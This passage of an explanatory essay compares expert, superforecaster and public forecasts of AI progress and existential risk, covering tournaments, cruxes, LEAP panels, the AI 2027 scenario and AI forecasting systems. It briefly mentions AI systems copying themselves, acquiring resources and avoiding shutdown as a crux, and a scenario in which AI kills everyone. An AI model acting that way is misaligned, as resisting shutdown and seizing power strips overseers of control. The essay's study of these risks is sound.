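The researchers then asked the same people again, this time showing them eight or ten unlikely events with their probabilities written as odds. A person's chance of dying from a lightning strike, for instance, is around 1 in 300,000. The median for human extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

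The lower numbers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, and used whatever number seemed to express that.

As of September 2024, the researchers had not repeated this test with experts or superforecasters. An institute employee expected the effect on them to be smaller, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But an effect a thousand times smaller could still change an estimate by a factor of 600. The tournament's figures are therefore more useful for comparing groups who answered the same question than for measuring the risk.

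### Scoring the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

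Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

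By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

In all of these examples, superforecasters expected less change than experts did. This made them less accurate on AI, where change was fast, and more accurate on climate technologies such as carbon capture, where it was slow. The tie between the groups may therefore depend on the mix of questions. A tournament with more questions about AI, for example, might have favored the experts.

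Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Having either expertise or forecasting skill therefore seems to make forecasts much more accurate.

But individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. These rules do well on such questions, but they would miss the kind of sudden change that people worried about existential risk want to predict.

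Combining forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, equivalent to about the 84th percentile of the group. There is weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is consistent with the cost backtests, in which simple trends were hard to improve on.

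### Whether short-range accuracy shows whom to trust

When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy scores with their estimates of long-term risk, every correlation was close to zero. The researchers had hoped the scores would help settle the argument about 2100. If the most accurate participants had been the most worried, that would have been a reason to take the higher estimates more seriously.

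This undermines the promising strategy of finding accurate people and listening to them, which gave the Good Judgment Project its best forecasts. Suppose an official starts by averaging the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which gives about 1.7%. If the experts had clearly been more accurate, the official might have given them 80% of the weight, raising the estimate to about 2.5%. Because the groups tied, the scores give no reason to favor either one. Keeping only the most accurate people from both groups wouldn't help either, since they were about as worried as everyone else.

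One likely reason is that participants who disagreed about 2100 made mostly similar forecasts for 2024. Karger compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-range questions on which their median forecasts differed much. If both groups make the same short-range forecasts, the outcomes can't show which group is right about 2100.

The result doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. Nobody knows the true risk, so the researchers could compare short-range accuracy with people's opinions about 2100, but couldn't check whether those opinions were accurate. The test was also fairly weak, because scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, and a true correlation of 0.15 could easily have looked like zero even if all 169 people were included.

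More questions resolve in 2030, and some divide the groups more clearly. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, that would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, because they gave that outcome nine times as much probability. If he doesn't, that would be only very weak evidence for the superforecasters' view, because they gave that outcome about 1.09 times as much probability (99% against 91%).

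### Looking for evidence that would change minds

An obvious criticism of the XPT is that participants had too many topics to discuss any properly. In April and May 2023, the institute followed the tournament with a study of AI risk alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the concerned group. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

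Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagree.

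The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would usually resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. For each of about 40 candidate cruxes, they estimated the probability of the event in question, and the probability they would give to an AI catastrophe if the event happened and if it didn't.

In an example from the institute, a participant who puts the risk at 25% thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the current estimate:

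0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

If it didn't, the participant would already expect to revise their estimate in a particular direction and should do so now. In a good crux, the two possible estimates are far apart and neither outcome is too unlikely.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR (the group behind the time-horizon measure) or a similar organization would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

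### Why a good question closes so little of the gap

No single question is likely to close a large gap between two sides' estimates of a risk, for a mathematical reason. If both sides give an event the same probability, each expects that learning whether it happens will leave its own estimate of the risk unchanged on average, so the gap should also stay the same on average. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how likely its answers are.

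Skeptics gave METR's finding about a 1% chance. According to Karger, it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Now suppose a concerned participant gives it a 40% chance, and would move from 25% to 34% if it happened and 19% if it didn't. These last figures are made up, but they show how much depends on who is right about the short run:

| Who is right about the finding | Its true probability | Average gap afterward |
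|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 1% | 19.0 points |
| Concerned participant | 40% | 24.5 points |

The gap starts at 24.9 points. It shrinks noticeably if the skeptic is right, because the concerned participant will probably see years pass without the evidence they feared. If the concerned participant is right, the gap hardly changes, because the skeptic will still think the risk is only 1%.

The study may underestimate how much people will learn by 2030. Participants considered one question at a time, and several surprises in the same direction might change their minds much more than any one of them would. Participants may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. Karger says he hasn't seen good data on whether people can predict them.

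AI's economic effects in the next few years and its progress on many capabilities were poor cruxes because they did not seem to matter much to either side. Better forecasts of them could be useful for other reasons, but probably wouldn't settle the disagreement about existential risk. The concerned group cared more about whether researchers were learning to control AI systems, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030.

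Over longer periods, the two sides' forecasts were surprisingly close. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

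Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents. Events before 2030 seem unlikely to settle which starting point is better. Not all the skeptics thought the risk was acceptable, and one wrote that a 1% risk counted as high.

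### Conditional trees

Asking about every combination of events is impractical, because 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers. A conditional tree includes only the most useful combinations. In a separate project, the institute builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts.

Suppose an expert puts the chance of a disaster at 5%. The researchers look for the early event that would change this estimate most. They find one with a 30% chance, and the estimate would rise to 12% if it happened and fall to 2% if it didn't. They then look for the best next question in each case. If the first event has happened, a second event with a 50% chance might move the estimate to 20% or 4%. If the first hasn't happened, the second might not matter, and a different question would be more useful.

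A tree of questions gives policymakers a short list of things to watch and a reason for watching each. It requires more assumptions than a simple list of warning signs, because the forecasters have to judge the order in which things will happen. It also shows only what experts think would change their minds, and if they are wrong about that, it will point policymakers to the wrong questions.

### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

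The XPT used a form of reciprocal scoring, paying participants for predicting what superforecasters and experts would say. Karger stresses that the choice of group matters, since predicting what a random stranger thinks about a complicated topic gives forecasters little reason to study the topic.

He and his coauthors tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-range questions whose answers they could check. One group of 500 received no reward for accuracy, a second was paid according to a proper scoring rule, and the third was rewarded for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group.

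This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder, and that the effort improves their answers when the people they are predicting are accurate. Superforecasters are accurate on short-range questions, but it is much less clear that they are accurate about 2100, and the experiment couldn't test that.

The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how reciprocal scoring can reward people for repeating a group's mistakes. Someone who privately thought AI had a 50% chance of reaching gold-medal level by July 2025 would have scored best by giving the superforecasters' answer, 2.3%. They would have received the reward long before the result proved the group wrong.

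This also makes one of the XPT's findings hard to interpret. The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have had better judgment in general, which would be a reason to trust their low estimates. The finding could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do, which would have made it easier for someone with low estimates to predict superforecasters' low estimates, whatever the true risk was.

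Karger and colleagues (2022) recommend using reciprocal scores cautiously, trusting them only where they reduce random variation or bias in people's forecasts, or help predict outcomes that researchers can check. They report a strong correlation between these scores and ordinary accuracy, but only at short range.

### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

The XPT relied on open argument between two opposing groups. A study led by MIT researchers and published in June 2026 instead used the Delphi method's anonymous rounds. According to the trade publication IDM, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds in late 2025.

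The panel rated 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of power. It judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel expected every risk to fall if people adopted cost-effective precautions, but it expected five to stay above 10%.

These numbers look far more alarming than the XPT's, but the definition of catastrophe was much broader, covering more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An XPT catastrophe would kill roughly 800 million people. A single hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses, so someone could, without contradiction, expect several catastrophes by the panel's definition and none by the XPT's.

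After three rounds, the experts did not agree on priorities. When they named their top three concerns, the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of their lists. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5%. IDM reports the panel's conclusions but not how its ratings changed between rounds, so it is unclear whether the feedback brought the experts closer to agreement.

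One advantage of the panel's forecasts over forecasts for 2100 is that they can be tested soon. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening by 2030, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. The real risks overlap, so the panel's ratings imply a lower figure, but if none happens by then, that will be some evidence that the ratings were too high. Deaths and financial losses should be fairly easy to check, although people may disagree about whether AI caused them. Damage to democracy will be much harder to judge.

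## Recent forecasts of AI progress compared with events

AI is currently the best test of technology forecasting. Since 2021, several groups have recorded numerical forecasts of what AI systems could do by a given date, and many of those dates have passed. Most of the forecasts looked only one to three years ahead, so they can't show how well anyone predicts 2040. But they concern an invention whose limits nobody knows, so they are closer to the problem of existential risk than forecasts about elections or borders are.

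Participants in the XPT underestimated progress in AI. Other records show that this mistake was common, though some forecasters made the opposite one.

### Steinhardt's contests

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best AI scores on several tests in June of each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of competition math problems, and the best score at the time was about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%, roughly what they had expected for 2025. They also underestimated scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but slightly overestimated progress at recognizing images altered to fool the software.

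Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. That year, he and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were well calibrated on MATH and MMLU, while the XPT's superforecasters underestimated progress. Two tests in one year are weak but encouraging evidence that people can learn from a large error.

Before these contests, there was little reason to expect forecasters to underestimate the speed of AI progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI forecasting questions, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

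### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. LEAP regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and puts the same questions to members of the public. The questions cover test scores, scientific discovery, robotics, hiring, data centers and security. Most of the panel's superforecasters qualified in the IARPA tournament and the rest on Good Judgment Open, a public site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

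Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the panel's forecasts with events. The table combines his figures with the institute's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems), end of 2026 | Under 32% for most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
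| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), 2026 | 14% (median expert) | At least 33% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |

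The forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath. Todd was more optimistic than most panelists, but even he didn't expect AI to score 97% until 2030, and it came within three points of that more than three years early.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the survey closed, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030. The result is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, this set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts had predicted about two. Before that, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%,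 which is hard to explain by luck.

The METR forecasts are the most revealing because the panelists made them after a year of surprises. METR's 80% time horizon is like its 50% horizon, but the model has to succeed more often, so the tasks are shorter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

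Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the long-run trend METR had reported in 2025. The experts' median was therefore about what they would have gotten by extending that trend. Their starting figure may have been out of date, though, because METR takes time to test new models. Some of the progress the experts failed to predict had probably already happened when they answered.

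### What AI researchers expected in mathematics

Surveys of AI researchers cover many more people than LEAP does. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, the researchers' median estimate was about 2054.

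In September 2026, AI seems to have solved an open problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Their proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

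Researchers with a median of 2054 could still have thought early success possible. Someone with that median who thought success was equally likely in every remaining year would have given it about a 3% chance by November 2026. Other forecasters gave similar figures much later. Todd gave 7% for the period up to December 2027. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who did predict it, in July 2025.

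Researchers' forecasts of broader milestones had already been shifting to earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that their median year for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. For the full automation of labor, it moved from 2164 to 2116. Describing the same milestone differently can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so none of these dates is reliable.

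The direction of the changes is more informative. Until an event happens, a calibrated group's median date for it should tend to move later as the earliest possible dates pass. A median that moves 13 years earlier in one year suggests that the original forecast gave too little weight to rapid progress.

### Which groups came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that when leaders say something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months.

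The claim about experts and superforecasters is independently supported by the XPT results and by the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that when LEAP's experts and superforecasters disagreed, the experts tended to predict more progress. But the two groups gave similar answers to most questions, and by spring 2026 superforecasters were slightly ahead of experts on the METR questions. Much of the error seems to have been common to both groups.

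Todd's claim about company leaders is weaker. LEAP's forecasters all answer the same questions, set in advance, while company leaders choose what to predict and rarely give probabilities. Anyone comparing them with a panel has to decide afterward which of the leaders' statements to count.

Todd's choice of evidence also favors his conclusion. He concentrates on mathematics, coding and revenue, where growth was very fast, over an 18-month period he picked after seeing what happened. He also has a stake in the result, because in March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he is candid about his errors. For three of the five formal forecasts he reviews, the outcome fell within his stated range, while the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

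A survey with questions fixed in advance gave more mixed results. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. OpenAI's o3 model appeared while the survey was open, so the starting values include it where it changed them.

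| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
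| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one. Forecasters badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. They followed AI closely, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than most LEAP panelists' forecasts for the end of 2026, which were made months later. The two surveys may not have scored FrontierMath exactly the same way, but the comparison suggests that following a field closely can matter more than general forecasting skill.

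Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in forecasting AI progress as those who expected it later.

One survey question closer to existential risk was whether OpenAI would raise its danger rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' ability to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median forecaster gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats. But OpenAI's criteria for "high" also covered models that gave meaningful help to people with basic training, and forecasters did not expect that so soon.

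### The "AI 2027" scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published "AI 2027", a detailed story about AI progress over the next few years. Its best-known author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had earlier reviewed the Good Judgment Project's findings. In the story, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027, and each generation builds a smarter one. In one ending, the AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030.

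*AI 2027* contains many numbers that people can check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress through the end of 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70 to 90%. The scenario predicted AI taking over AI research about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would take 32 to 51 months and happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and December 2028.

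The 65% figure depends on how the forecasters averaged their results. They grouped related predictions before averaging, while counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They were also grading their own work. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, the leading company was earning about $65 billion a year, far above the scenario's $38 billion.

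Even at 65% of the scenario's pace, something it put two years away would take about three. That is a much smaller error than most panels made on FrontierMath or the Millennium problems. But the scenario's most important predictions, about AI taking over research and what follows, are still unresolved.

The title *AI 2027* has caused confusion because 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, not his median. If someone gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. Since then, he has kept changing both his dates and the milestone they refer to.

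| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AI rapidly improving itself | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software.

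When the forecast dates moved later, critics took the change as proof that the AI 2027 scenario had been baseless. In November 2025, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027 and that national policy rested on a fantasy. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the AI Futures Project team now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s. The team's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected that several of the newspapers had attributed another team member's estimates to Kokotajlo. It also acknowledged that the team had not reported its medians prominently.

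Forecast dates then moved earlier again. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the increase due to help from AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

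Everyone involved in the AI Futures Project's update now expects AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of the first milestone arriving on that schedule at somewhat under 50%. He adds that even Kokotajlo, who had predicted some of the fastest progress, underestimated its speed, giving only about a 4% chance to the acceleration that occurred.

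Forecasters can reasonably revise a forecast in either direction as the news changes, and one whose revisions always go the same way should have made a larger revision the first time. But an official who relied on Kokotajlo's estimates would have heard 2027, then 2029, then 2027 again within two years, so a policy that only makes sense for one of those dates would have been a poor choice throughout.

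### Forecasts that were too fast

Some well-known people expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had been settled by September 2026. The only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

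The site, whose author is unnamed, lists the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so one success in five is not a fair measure of company leaders' accuracy. The list is still useful for balancing Todd's selection. Predictions about robotics have failed too. In 2019, Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road by the following year, but it had none.

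Anthropic has predicted that powerful AI could arrive by early 2027, a forecast that is about to resolve. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a checkable claim and gave it about a 6% chance.

People who expected AI to affect the economy slowly have been more accurate. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output, as he and most other forecasters predicted.

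Even on software, how well the forecasts match events depends on the measure. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data from inside OpenAI and Google on the work that staff give to AI systems. The systems succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 to 41 times longer, and those in the original "AI 2027" forecast were more than 100 times longer.

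Those figures don't show that METR's measurements were wrong. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be ten times as fast on a familiar task. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. But if he is even roughly right, forecasters can underestimate progress in test scores and overestimate progress in ordinary work in the same year. Forecasts about ordinary work matter more for judging how soon AI could take over research.

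### Why so many forecasts were too slow

Forecasters may have made a single mistake that observers have counted many times. Most of the surprises in mathematics, coding and revenue came from the same improvements in the same few companies' models. If 20 questions have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other, they provide about as much information as two independent questions (20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). Some experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten take this view and expect the errors to even out later. Events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, and if many forecasts depend on the same underlying event, that one time will look like a long list of failures.

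This is a reasonable defense of any one round of forecasts, but it is harder to apply to several, because forecasters in each new round knew how the previous one had turned out. Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH in 2021, on the XPT's tests in 2022 and on LEAP's in 2025. If each round had been equally likely to err either way, all three would have underestimated progress one time in eight. This suggests a bias but doesn't establish one, especially since the Metaculus crowd in 2023 and AI Digest's forecasters in 2025 did fairly well.

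Another explanation is that people misread how test scores rise. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate that an increase from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. If the odds of solving a problem double every few months, a score of 2% rises to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25% and then 40%. A forecaster who extends the first two-point increase in a straight line would expect only about 12% after those five doublings.

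If this explanation is right, forecasts should be too low for tests on which AI is just starting to succeed, and less so, or even too high, for tests on which scores are already near the top. The data fit this fairly well. Forecasts were too low for LiveCodeBench Pro, where scores started at about 7%, and for OSWorld and Cybench, where they started at 25% and 35%. They were too high for SWE-bench Verified, where scores started at 72%. But misreading the curves can't be the only problem, because forecasters also missed annualized revenue by almost half, and revenue has no 100% ceiling.

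A third explanation is superforecasters' habit of staying close to base rates. This caution works well in most fields, but Astral Codex Ten suggests that in AI it may do worse than reasoning from a big idea, such as the theory that models keep improving as companies make them larger. Todd describes similar caution in his own forecasts. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier trend, so he often guessed halfway between the two.

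Cautious forecasts can be too low when growth is very fast, as happened with the revenue forecasts. Many of AI Digest's forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. They also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

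Experts also underestimated how fast most energy technologies would get cheaper, which suggests that they generally underestimate rapid change. But in the XPT, the superforecasters' caution made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Base rates may therefore be a good default except when growth is unusually fast, which forecasters can't always predict. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI early were no more accurate, which also counts against simply replacing base rates with a single big theory.

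Finally, people may remember the underestimates because they make better stories. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis gets more attention than a survey that predicted test scores to within a point. Ruling this out would require scoring every question in a survey, including the dull ones, against the outcome and a simple trend. This is possible with LEAP because the institute publishes all its questions and forecasts. If the full set shows no tendency to underestimate, selective memory was the main cause. If the underestimates occur mostly at low starting scores, the shape of the curves explains them. If they also appear in revenue and other quantities without a ceiling, forecasters are probably too cautious about growth itself. If future forecasts turn out too fast about as often as too slow, a single correlated mistake would be the best explanation.

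### Whether forecasters improved after feedback

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is a technology like electricity and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters closed about half the gap with experts, as good forecasters should after underestimating AI progress.

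Changing an estimate doesn't necessarily improve it, though, and nobody will know which estimates for 2040 were better until that year. The same survey's near-term forecasts are a better test, and the METR results suggest that panelists were still underestimating the pace of AI progress in spring 2026. The median expert also didn't expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability until 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

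The LEAP experts' views on AGI remained far from those of the AI Futures Project. LEAP defined AGI as AI that outperforms most professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree it existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. METR's study of Anthropic came six months later, so the experts may have changed their answers since.

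The clearest signs of improvement come from individuals. Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023 were well calibrated after he saw how badly the first year's forecasts had done. Todd says he corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterward. His forecast of a six-hour METR horizon by the end of 2026 was closer than the panel's. But both men chose to publish their records, and people whose forecasts got worse have less reason to do that.

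LEAP can provide a fairer test. Many of its questions about 2026 resolve within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions like the LiveCodeBench Pro one and examine their views on other topics. If the same people do best on questions about 2027, that would suggest that some forecasters have learned how AI progresses. If the leaders change every year, the best scores in 2026 may have gone to people who happened to expect the most progress.

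## AI systems as forecasters

The language models whose progress LEAP's panelists tried to predict can now make forecasts themselves. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. An official who could afford one human forecast a month could ask an AI system hundreds of questions, including what would happen under each of a dozen policies. The answers would help with existential risk only if they were accurate on long-range questions about technology and policy, and most of the evidence so far is about short-range questions.

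### How an AI forecasting system works

A chatbot will give a probability as soon as someone asks for one. Dedicated forecasting systems do more work first. One recent tournament question was whether a US state or EU country would restrict data-center development by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes the system built by Cassi AI, which would handle such a question roughly as follows:

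1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as which legislatures have bills pending, and writes search queries for each.
2. It retrieves documents and discards those that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several language models read what is left and make their own forecasts.
4. Another model analyzes their reasoning and produces the final probability.

Much of this resembles what the Good Judgment Project's teams did when they shared news, argued and combined their answers. Other developers add their own sources. The British startup Mantic, for example, gives its system paywalled datasets.

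Developers can also give an AI system a snapshot of past data, change its instructions and rerun it on the same old questions as often as they like, which trainers of human forecasters cannot do.

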